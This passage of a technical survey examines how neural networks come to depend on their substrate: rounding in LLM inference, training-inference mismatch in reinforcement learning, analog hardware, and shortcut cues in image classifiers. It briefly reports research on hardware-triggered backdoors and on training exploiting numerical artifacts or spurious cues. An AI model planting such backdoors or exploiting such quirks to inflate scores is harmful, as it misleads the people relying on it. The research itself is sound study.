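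Using up to 1,048,576 copies per step, they trained a small language model that uses only 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127. The model has no separate nonlinear functions and relies on the arithmetic to clip any result outside this range. Its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a conventional model they trained by backpropagation in 32-bit arithmetic. The two models have different designs, so the comparison doesn't show how much the clipping contributed. This use of clipping was also deliberate, and an engineer can list it as a requirement and reproduce it on other hardware.

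Tom Murphy's *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023) uses ordinary rounding for the same purpose. *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025) explains that a mathematically linear function can become nonlinear when the computer rounds the result of each step.

### Why a language model's answer depends on the machine

Developers train nearly all large language models by backpropagation, so the arithmetic is less likely to shape them, but it still affects their output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 7 bits for the fraction, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Another 16-bit format, FP16, has 10 bits for the fraction but covers a much narrower range of sizes. The 32-bit format is called FP32.

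Because of rounding, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just large enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each result rounds back to 1. In FP32, both orders give the same total.

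Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide long sums among many cores and combine the partial results. The division depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work, and the batch size (the number of requests handled together).

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable token, so in exact arithmetic each model would have given the same answers on all 12 set-ups. Accuracy varied most for a DeepSeek reasoning model on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems. In FP16 it was 5.74 points, and in FP32 it was zero.

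On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the same model's score in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points across set-ups, even though more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The differences begin where two tokens are almost equally likely. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while on another set-up it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once the chosen tokens differ, the model continues from different text, and its reasoning can change.

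Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputed this explanation. The lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results each time. It argued that a user's answers vary mainly because the server groups each request with other people's requests, in batches of varying size.

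The lab then sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and again had it choose the most probable token. Of the 1,000 answers, 80 were distinct. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant GPU programs with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This slowed generation; in a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

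LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same method to SGLang, a program for running language models. The lab's method still gives different results on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this problem by restricting all the arithmetic to one standard operation.

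Other people's requests affected the model's answers about Feynman much as a soldering iron affected some of Layzell's oscillators. The oscillators stopped working, but both answers about Feynman's birthplace are right, since Queens is part of New York City. These experiments show that language models are sensitive to their arithmetic. For this to be a hidden dependency, the model would also have to do worse when the arithmetic changes.

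### Do models score best with a particular arithmetic?

A model that relied on one kind of rounding would tend to score higher with that rounding than with any other, even after many repeats. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the three formats on two sets of competition problems. They used a smaller DeepSeek model, limited its answers to about 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, and sampled 32 answers to each question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

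| Problems and length limit | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23, 8,000 tokens | 50.38 | 50.60 | 51.54 |
| AMC23, 32,000 tokens | 62.35 | 63.10 | 62.42 |
| AIME24, 8,000 tokens | 22.60 | 20.10 | 22.30 |
| AIME24, 32,000 tokens | 29.90 | 30.94 | 28.44 |

No format is consistently best. FP16 scores lowest on AIME24 with the shorter limit and highest with the longer one. No two formats differ by more than 2.5 points in any row.

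Some of Yuan and colleagues' results also suggest that no set-up had a real advantage. When they sampled 16 answers per AIME'24 problem from the larger DeepSeek model in BF16, its average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.72 points across six set-ups. With 64 answers per problem, this fell to 0.37 points, whereas averaging more answers would not have removed a real advantage. In FP32, where rounding hardly matters, the standard deviation with 64 answers was higher, at 0.74 points, so chance is enough to explain the variation in both formats.

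These results come from small models on mathematics problems, but they are evidence against any large dependence on the number format, the batch size or the number of GPUs. Such a dependence is possible in principle. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) deliberately altered image classifiers so that a prediction depended on the type of GPU. Nothing in their work suggests that ordinary training does this.

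### Two programs with the same weights

Rounding has a much larger effect during reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that current systems generate answers with one program, the inference engine, and calculate weight updates with another, the training engine. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic differently and so give slightly different probabilities for the same token.

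The usual update is correct on average only if the answers are sampled with the same probabilities that appear in its gradient. Importance sampling, the standard correction, multiplies each update by π/μ, where π is the answer's probability in the training engine and μ its probability in the inference engine. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small errors can build up. If π is 0.1% higher than μ for each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2.7. Researchers often cap the ratio or apply it to each token separately, which makes the updates less erratic but leaves some bias.

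Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. When the lab did not correct for numerical differences between the engine that generated answers and the engine that updated the weights, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the lab corrected for the differences with importance sampling, and also when it eliminated them by making the two engines agree to the last bit.

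*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of rounding more thoroughly. The researchers built an inference engine called VeXact that reproduces the training engine's probabilities exactly, and compared it with vLLM, a widely used inference engine. A model with 30 billion weights trained using vLLM improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on separate test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The same model trained using VeXact kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a test score of 0.534. VeXact also did better in runs with smaller models and other random seeds.

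Rounding can therefore determine whether a training run succeeds. However, it is the training process that is sensitive here, and a model that collapses does not benefit from the rounding.

### Proposed fixes, and a dispute about the cause

Qi and colleagues argue that the main problem is BF16. FP16 has three more bits for the fraction, so its steps are eight times finer. In their measurements, it made the mismatch for whole answers about 24 times smaller. FP16's narrower range can turn small gradients into zero, but training software already prevents this by scaling the loss up before calculating the gradients, then scaling the gradients back down.

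To test the change, they chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound training method should bring its accuracy to nearly 100%. In BF16, accuracy with a standard method peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. The best correction prevented the collapse, but the model learned slowly and reached 95%. In FP16, even a basic method reached 99%.

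Qi and colleagues take the remaining four points as evidence of a "deployment gap", meaning that training tunes the weights to the training engine, but people use the model through the inference engine. This would be a dependency on the substrate. But they compared two training runs, and the BF16 run may have done worse only because it learned slowly. Scoring one set of weights in both engines would test the gap more directly.

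Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, disagree that precision is the main issue. In their experiments, switching to FP16 did not prevent collapse. The mismatch in a 4-billion-weight model rose sharply at around step 300, just as its accuracy fell. Making the training steps ten times smaller suppressed the mismatch, although the arithmetic was unchanged. The researchers suspect that large, noisy steps move the weights into regions where rounding errors have more effect. Their fix is to start reducing the step size after the average length of the model's answers suddenly jumps, which tended to happen well before a collapse.

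Part of the disagreement may come from mixing two kinds of mismatch, one caused by rounding and the other by old weights. Many systems let the inference engine keep using old weights for a while as the training engine updates its own. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two effects by also running the old weights through the training engine. With an inference engine that used 8-bit numbers, rounding changed token probabilities by about 2% throughout training, while the difference due to old weights grew about a hundredfold.

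The two effects also needed different corrections. With 8-bit rounding and no correction, a small model solved 26.4% of its arithmetic puzzles after 40 steps, compared with 46.5% without the mismatch. Subtracting the average bias that rounding adds to each update brought the score back to 46.5%. When the weights were out of date, the model solved only 12.2% with the same correction, and 32.0% when importance sampling was added. Li and colleagues therefore recommend treating the two effects separately and updating the inference engine's weights once the probabilities differ too much.

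Their runs lasted only 40 steps, so they do not rule out the later growth that Zhang and colleagues saw. Qi and colleagues also report that the mismatch grew before each collapse. Training may make the models more sensitive to rounding by pushing their weights towards regions where it matters more. But their rewards fall at the same time, whereas exploiting rounding errors would raise them.

### How to test a large model for exploitation

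The study with VeXact comes closest to claiming exploitation, stating that in one common set-up "the optimizer exploits numerical artifacts" in the training engine. To test this, the researchers checked whether each update raised the probability of tokens from better-than-average answers and lowered that of tokens from worse ones. In the first ten steps of a run with vLLM, 17.3% of the changes went the wrong way, compared with none with VeXact.

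This shows that rounding misdirects some of the updates, but not that a model exploited a rounding error to earn more reward, the way Foerster's network used underflow to raise its score. The reward came from answers that vLLM generated, so changes that helped only in the training engine's arithmetic would not have increased the reward.

A direct test would be to train copies of one model under two kinds of arithmetic and score each copy many times under both. If each copy scored better under the arithmetic it was trained with, that would show a dependency. To show that training had exploited the arithmetic, researchers would also need evidence that the arithmetic affected which weights training favoured. Apparently nobody has published such a test for a large language model.

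Reinforcement learning rewards measured behaviour, so in principle it could favour weights that benefit from a quirk of the inference engine. It is less likely to favour quirks that depend on the batch size, because the batch usually changes as some answers finish before others. A model that relied on one exact order of addition would often lose the benefit, like the robot controllers that Garvie and colleagues tested in randomly chosen halves of a chip. Training is more likely to favour a quirk of the number format, which normally stays the same throughout a run. Sarkar and colleagues' integer model shows that a search can build a language model around such a fixed property when its designers intend it to.

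## Neural networks trained on analog hardware

Physical neural networks are the closest modern relatives of the evolved circuits. In these networks, an analog device such as a laser, a vibrating plate or a grid of memory cells does some or all of the calculation, and no two copies of the device calculate in exactly the same way. A digital chip whose gates work as designed follows a network's formula exactly, except for rounding.

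Researchers build neural networks on analog hardware mainly to save energy. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) sorts these networks into two kinds. In an isomorphic network, each part of the hardware performs an operation from an ordinary network's formula, such as multiplying inputs by weights. In a broken-isomorphism network, the device transforms its inputs according to its own physics, and training adjusts that transformation directly. Engineers building isomorphic hardware try to suppress physical effects that are missing from the formula, but a broken-isomorphism network can use those effects, as Thompson's tone circuit did.

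### Physics-aware training

Backpropagation needs a formula, and nobody has an exact one for a vibrating plate. One solution is to build a digital model of the device, train the model, and copy the resulting settings to the device. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, introduced physics-aware training, which also uses the device itself:

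1. The computer sends a training example and the current settings to the device.
2. The device transforms them, and the equipment measures the output.
3. The computer compares the output with the right answer.
4. Using an approximate digital model of the device, the computer estimates how each setting affects the error.
5. The computer adjusts the settings and moves on to the next example.

In symbols, new θ = θ − η × (∂f_model/∂θ) × (∂L/∂y), where θ is a setting, η is the step size, f_model is the digital model, L is the loss and y is the real device's measured output.

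Suppose a device should multiply its input by θ but also adds a stray 0.3, which the computer's model of the device leaves out. The input is 1 and the right output is 1. Training wholly in simulation gives θ = 1, so the real device outputs 1.3. In physics-aware training, the computer measures that 1.3 and uses the model to work out how to change θ. In the model, as in the device, a lower θ gives a lower output, so the computer reduces θ until it reaches 0.7 and the device outputs 1. This method only needs the model to be roughly right about the direction of each change.

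A setting of 0.7 works better than 1 on this device, but it would work worse on a device without the stray 0.3. By the test used for the evolved circuits, training selected 0.7 because of the stray effect. But training only corrected for that effect, whereas the tone circuit relied on a stray effect to measure time.

Wright and colleagues compared physics-aware training with training in simulation on a spoken-vowel task. They encoded 12 measurements of each vowel in the spectrum of a laser pulse and sent it through a crystal that doubles the light's frequency. They did this five times in a row, using about 250 trainable physical settings, and identified the vowel, one of seven, from the final spectrum. Physics-aware training reached 93% accuracy. Settings trained in simulation never exceeded about 40% on the real equipment, even though the digital model was very accurate and included the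 noise. Small errors in each simulated layer carry over to the next, so training fits the later layers to inputs they won't receive on the real equipment.

On MNIST, the handwritten digits that Foerster also used, a network built around a vibrating metal plate reached 87% accuracy, and one built around a transistor circuit reached 93%. When the researchers removed the plate and trained only the digital steps around it, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, so the first network's performance depended on the plate. Each network ran on the apparatus it was trained on, so these figures don't show how well it would do with another plate or transistor.

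Physics-aware training fails if the digital model differs too much from the device. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, simulated an optical network with large manufacturing errors. Physics-aware training reached 67.7% accuracy on MNIST, slightly less than the 69.1% they got by training on an error-free model alone.

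Other methods need no digital model. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes equilibrium propagation, which works on circuits that settle into a state of minimum energy. The circuit settles twice, first freely and then with a weak push on its outputs towards the right answer. Each weight changes according to the difference between the squared voltages across its component in the two states. The gradient therefore comes from the circuit's own physics, so training could in principle use effects that nobody had modelled and that ordinary backpropagation misses. According to Momeni and colleagues, as of 2024 no training method for physical networks had matched the scale and performance of backpropagation on digital ones.

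### Voltages evolved in a disordered material

Evolution does not need a model either. Bose, Lawrence and colleagues used it in *Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable boolean logic* (2015). Others had proposed and simulated similar schemes, but *Light-stimulable molecules/nanoparticles networks for switchable logical functions and reservoir computing* (2018) describes the 2015 work as the experimental demonstration.

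The material is a network of gold nanoparticles surrounded by electrodes. Researchers search for electrode voltages that make the output current behave like a logic gate, using a fitness function to score how closely it does so. Nobody designs the paths that current takes between the particles. Mensing, van der Wiel and Heuer (2023) explain in *A kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Boolean Logic Functionality* that one network can act as any Boolean gate with the right voltages. Their simulations also showed that additional electrodes help, especially close to the output.

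Because the particles lie differently in every network, there is no particular reason to expect voltages that produce an AND gate in one to do so in another. A later device provides some evidence of this. Wilfred van der Wiel, a co-author of the 2015 paper, has since worked on units whose output current depends on the voltages at seven input electrodes. In *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection*, Van den Belt, Escudero and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of these units to separate two groups of points. They used gradient training on models fitted to measurements of real units. The training also selected which electrodes received the data and which received adjustable control voltages.

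There are 210 possible ways to connect the device, so any five would account for about 2.4% of runs by chance. On one device, the five most common choices made up 38% of the runs for one task and 50% for another. On a second device, the five most common choices were different and made up 40% and 22%. The best way to connect the device therefore depends on the individual copy. Van den Belt and colleagues do not report how much accuracy a network loses when it uses the connections chosen for the other device.

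### Weights stored as conductances

For language models, researchers have turned to a more regular design called analog in-memory computing. A grid of memory cells stores each weight as an electrical conductance, and the inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage, and the currents in a column add up:

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

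The grid multiplies weights by inputs, which makes up most of a network's arithmetic, without moving the weights to a processor. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites studies that project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100, a widely used GPU.

The grid never holds exactly the weights that training produced. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by IBM, describes several sources of error. The equipment writes and checks each cell repeatedly, but a small error, called programming noise, remains until the cell is rewritten. Read noise changes from moment to moment. In phase-change memory, a common type of cell, the conductance also drifts downwards over time. The converters between digital numbers and analog signals add rounding errors. The pattern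 of noise differs from chip to chip.

*Memory Is All You Need* (2024) explains that a single correction factor can compensate for part of the drift. If the conductances have fallen by 10% on average, dividing the outputs by 0.9 restores their overall size but does not correct for differences in drift between cells.

### Training with injected noise

Hardware-aware training prepares a network for these errors by adding artificial ones. Büchel and colleagues added random noise to every weight whenever the model processed training text:

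noisy weight = w + γ × w_max × τ

Here w_max is the largest weight in the same column, τ is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and γ worked best at 0.02 to 0.03. If the largest weight is 0.5 and γ is 0.02, each weight typically moves by about 0.01. The program calculated the gradient using the noise-free weights. Because the noise changes on every pass, training can't fit the weights to one particular pattern of errors. Scoring circuits on several chips similarly stopped Thompson's search from relying on a single chip.

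The researchers also clipped unusually large weights after every step. Clipping helped more than adding noise, and combining the two worked best. A grid can represent only a limited range of conductances, and a few large weights force all the others into the lower end of that range, where the hardware's noise is largest relative to the weight.

They trained two models on 20 billion tokens of text that the original models had generated, less than 1% of what the original training used. Training Phi-3-mini, which has nearly 4 billion weights, took about 230 hours on 96 GPUs. They then simulated programming noise measured on a phase-change memory chip. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks, as percentages.

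| Model | Original, no noise | Original, with noise | Noise-trained, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 70.0 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.5 | 35.7 | 40.9 |

The noise-trained models still lost 3.8 and 4.6 points compared with the originals on digital hardware, partly because they also had to work with 8-bit inputs and outputs. However, their scores varied much less under noise than the originals' did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original Phi-3-mini averaged 58.5% over ten random draws of the noise, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, while the noise-trained version averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Each draw is like writing the model onto the hardware again, so two copies of the original could differ widely in ability.

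Noise also affected safety behaviour. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82.0% of harmful prompts without noise and 73.3% with it, while the noise-trained version's refusal rate fell only from 81.5% to 80.7%. Noise did not reduce refusals in the original Llama model, so this effect is not general.

Büchel and colleagues compared this method with training in which the weights pass through 4-bit rounding. When they added the hardware noise, the rounding-trained version of Phi-3-mini lost 5.1 points and the noise-trained version lost 2.2. The original model lost 8.0 points, more than either. They argue that the rounding-trained model overfits to rounding errors, which are always the same for a given weight. The comparison is not clean, because the rounding-trained model was tested with both rounded weights and noise.

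### A 14-billion-weight model without retraining

Karfakis and Gupta made pretrained models work on simulated analog arrays without changing what the models compute. They multiply the weights by a rotation R before storing them, and reverse the rotation digitally afterwards. In exact arithmetic, the two steps cancel:

Wx = Rᵀ(RWx)

On an analog array, the rotation spreads out extreme values. For example, it can turn outputs of (10, 0, 0, 0) into four values of size 5. The converter then has to cover only half the range, so its steps can be half as large. A similar rotation of the inputs spreads out the large weights further. Subtracting the average input removes a fixed part of the calculation, which a digital processor can do in advance.

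The largest model tested was Phi-4, with 14 billion weights. In ordinary arithmetic, it averaged 74.4% over four multiple-choice benchmarks on which guessing scores about 25%. It averaged 27.0% on a simulated array of resistive memory with 6-bit output converters, one day after programming. With the rotations and centring, it scored 72.2%.

Developers trained Phi-4 on digital hardware, so its collapse shows that a model can be sensitive to an analog array without having learned to exploit one. Its recovery shows that the problem was how the array represented the numbers, not the function the model had learned. On the two models that Büchel and colleagues had trained with noise, Karfakis and Gupta came within 1.3 points for Phi-3-mini and 2.7 for Llama-3.2-1B. In drift tests with 6-bit converters, their vision models lost at most 1.7 points over five days without recalibration.

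### Moving trained settings to a second device

The stray offset in the earlier example also shows how tuning to one device can increase the error on others. Suppose the offset varies from copy to copy, with an average of zero and an average square of v. Without correction, the expected squared error is v on every copy. A setting that cancels one copy's offset a leaves no error on that copy, but it leaves an error of b − a on a copy with offset b. If the offsets are independent, the average square of b − a is v + v, or 2v, so tuning to one device doubles the expected squared error on the others.

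Bashir, Behera and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks*, derive a general version for small manufacturing errors. If ℓ is the expected squared error of settings that ignore the individual chip, and tuning can remove a fraction f of it, then:

- expected error on the tuned chip = (1 − f) × ℓ
- expected error on any other chip = (1 + f) × ℓ

Tuning a network for one chip reduces its performance on each of the other chips, on average, by as much as it improves performance on that chip. In simulations of optical chips, this held closely when manufacturing variation was moderate and less well when it was large.

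They compared tuning to one chip with averaging the loss over 16 newly simulated chips at every training step, and tested both on 1,000 unseen chips. One of their tasks was to tell genuine banknotes from forgeries. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, the alternative was sharpness-aware training, which adds a penalty for steepness to the loss:

L + α × (size of ∂L/∂θ)

The penalty favours settings that can all shift slightly without much effect on the loss. Moving the settings to another device shifts them in roughly this way.

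*Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with real memristors, components whose conductance depends on the signals they have recently received. The method is a form of reservoir computing, so training adjusts only the weights on the measured outputs. The experiments compared weights trained on signals from one niobium oxide memristor with weights trained on signals from several, using the task of recognizing ten spoken digits. The table gives accuracy in percent.

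| Experiment | Tuned to one device, tested on it | Tuned to one device, tested elsewhere | Trained for robustness, tested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bashir and colleagues (simulated, largest variation) | at least 99.9 | 67.9 | 93.7 |
| Xu and colleagues (simulated) | 92.3 | 58.6 | 95.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues (measured) | 88 | 13.8 | 89.4 |

The largest of the three losses, from 88% to little better than the 10% expected from guessing, is also the only one measured on physical devices. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, settings tuned to one device reached 58.6% on others. Settings trained on an error-free model did better, reaching 69.1% on a device with similar errors, as the calculation above would predict.

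Zhang and colleagues also report a test with groups of three titanium oxide memristors. Weights trained on a single group scored 28.2%, 67.8% or 81.8% on a fourth group, depending on which of the three training groups was used, while weights trained on all three scored 92.4%. This test is weaker than it looks because two of the fourth group's memristors had already occupied the same positions in one of the training groups. A test on single devices avoids this overlap. With weights trained on device 9, the error in predicting a chaotic signal on device 8 was 0.270. Training on devices 1, 6 and 9 reduced it to 0.174. The total amount of training data was the same, so the improvement came from the variety of devices.

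The experiments with evolved circuits did not establish whether using varied hardware also helps on a device outside the search. The memristor results show that it can, though the gains were greatest when the new device fell within the range of variation in the training set. Bashir and colleagues found a related limit in simulation, where their method helped less when its model of how manufacturing errors vary together was wrong.

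Some tasks also tolerate a good deal of variation. In the banknote task, all the methods that Bashir and colleagues tried, including tuning to a single chip, averaged more than 99.5% on unseen chips when manufacturing variation was low. A classifier's answer changes only if the error is large enough to push an example across the boundary between two classes.

Temperature can matter as much as the choice of device. Xu and colleagues ran MNIST on a real optical chip, using settings trained on a model measured at 22 °C. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 80% to 7% as they varied the temperature from 21 to 23 °C. Thompson's tone circuit, by comparison, worked perfectly over a range of 10 degrees. With sharpness-aware training, the chip reached 97% accuracy at 22 °C. In a 20 °C room with the temperature control removed, it reached 91%, compared with 52% for ordinary training.

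### One device or any device

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued in 2022 that some future networks should each be tied to a single piece of hardware. He called this mortal computation because what such a network learns is useful only on that hardware and "dies with the hardware" (quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024). The approach saves energy by letting the hardware's natural physics do the computation, and this physics varies from copy to copy (*A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning*, 2024). Hinton wrote that "mortal computation may be the only option" for running a trillion-weight network on a few watts (quoted in *Physical Foundation Models*, 2026).

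Ulmann and colleagues similarly write that, for analog in-memory computing, developers must train a network, or at least fine-tune it, on the system that will run it, and may have to repeat this as the weights drift. Results from Büchel and colleagues and from Karfakis and Gupta suggest that this claim is too strong. Their models lost only a few points under random errors they had not been tuned to, although both groups used simulated noise.

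Hinton's argument is more convincing for hardware that does not follow a network's formula, but even then the trained parameters need not be tied to one device. *Cross-platform frequency-domain physical neural networks with identical models and parameters* (2026) reports running one set of trained parameters on three very different physical systems without adjusting the parameters for any of them. The parameters were portable because they relied on a property the systems share, the same kind of controllable nonlinear interaction between signals. Ordinary chips are interchangeable in the same way, because they share the digital abstraction. Nobody has yet tried this approach, or mortal computation, with anything near a trillion weights.

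Whether to tune a network to one device or train it to work on any device depends partly on how many copies there will be. Tuning gives the best score on that one device, which suits a single large installation or hardware that can easily retrain itself. A manufacturer of thousands of sensors would have to repeat the tuning for each one, and again whenever a component is replaced. Training for any device happens only once, but it sacrifices some accuracy. Even without noise, the noise-trained Phi-3-mini scored 1.6 points lower than the original, partly because of its 8-bit inputs and outputs.

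Developers can adjust a model for analog hardware without retraining its main weights by training adapters, which are small tables of extra weights. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, keep a language model's original weights fixed on noisy analog arrays and train adapters to suit both the task and the hardware's errors. They tested this on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights. Training the adapters in *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) requires only the statistics of the noise, not the exact weights on a particular chip, so one set could in principle serve every chip with similar noise.

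## Image classifiers that rely on the camera or the hospital

An image classifier's substrate includes its data pipeline, so the classifier can depend on its substrate even when its chip does the arithmetic correctly. Cameras, scanners and hospital routines leave marks on images. If a mark predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the intended use, it is a shortcut, and training will tend to favour a network that uses it.

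### Colour fringes from the lens

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, wanted a network to learn about objects from unlabelled photographs. A program cut two square patches from a photograph, the second from one of the eight positions around the first, and the network had to choose the right position. A network that recognises a wheel and a car door can work out that the door goes above the wheel. The researchers hoped that this task would force the network to learn what objects look like, which would help it with other tasks.

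The researchers had tried to block easier solutions. If the patches touched, the network could match lines and textures across the join, so they left a gap of 48 pixels between patches 96 pixels wide. They also moved each patch at random by up to 7 pixels, to keep the network from relying on long lines that continued across the gap.

Chromatic aberration gave the network another easy solution. A lens focuses different wavelengths of light slightly differently. In some cameras, this shrinks one colour channel, usually green, slightly towards the centre of the picture relative to the other two. Edges away from the centre therefore have green and magenta fringes, which get wider towards the border. The direction and width of the fringes show roughly where in the photograph a patch came from. A network can use them to locate both patches and solve the puzzle without recognising anything in the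 picture.

The shortcut gave right answers, so the puzzle score could not reveal it. Doersch and his colleagues noticed it when they looked at which patches the network treated as similar. Some patches matched others from the same place in different photographs because their fringes were alike, regardless of what the patches showed.

To check, the researchers trained another network to predict a patch's position directly. It was not very accurate overall, but on the 10% of photographs where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Any predictor looks better when judged only on its best photographs, so it is more convincing that the error on the best 10% rose to 0.321 after the researchers removed the colour cue.

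They removed the cue by shifting green and magenta towards grey. If c is a pixel's colour, written as its red, green and blue values, and a is the list (−1, 2, −1), then

new c = c − [(a · c) / (a · a)] × a

For a slightly green pixel with values (100, 130, 100), a · c is 60 and a · a is 6, so the program subtracts 10 × (−1, 2, −1) and gets (110, 110, 110), a neutral grey. People can hardly see the difference in a photograph. The researchers also tried keeping only one randomly chosen colour channel in each patch and replacing the other two with noise.

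Both fixes worked about equally well. The networks trained with them scored 45.7 and 46.3 out of 100 when reused to detect objects, compared with 39.8 for a network that had not trained on the puzzle. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) later proposed a gentler fix that blurs the colours but keeps the fine detail in brightness, because human vision is not very sensitive to fine colour detail.

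Part of the network's score came from a by-product of the equipment, as the evolved radio's did. Garvie and colleagues could stop their circuits from using leftover charge without knowing where it was, but the researchers could use these two fixes only after discovering that colour was the problem.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. To detect pneumonia, they trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They used the Indiana X-rays only for testing, and tested the NIH and Mount Sinai networks on patients who were not in the training data.

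They scored each network by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
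| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's X-rays separately. The combined set is easier because it includes pairs of X-rays from different hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so knowing the hospital is often enough to rank such a pair correctly.

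A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one scored 0.861. The hospitals' overall pneumonia rates roughly explain this score. If each patient with pneumonia is paired with each patient without it, the one with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the other at NIH in about 73% of pairs, so the rule ranked them correctly. In another 25%, both were at the same hospital, and a coin toss would get half of those right, bringing the total to about 0.86.

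To test whether the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
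| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. The more the rates differed, the better the networks did at those hospitals, but none of this improvement carried over to Indiana. This is good evidence of exploitation, because the researchers changed how useful the hospital was for prediction and the networks' behaviour changed with it.

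The size of the loss in Indiana is less certain because the data there included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each score could be off by 0.07 or more. In the first table, the networks trained on a single hospital did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at their own hospital. The network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop, but also the highest Indiana score. Its score of 0.931 on data from those two hospitals overstated how well it would perform elsewhere, but adding a second hospital did not necessarily make it worse.

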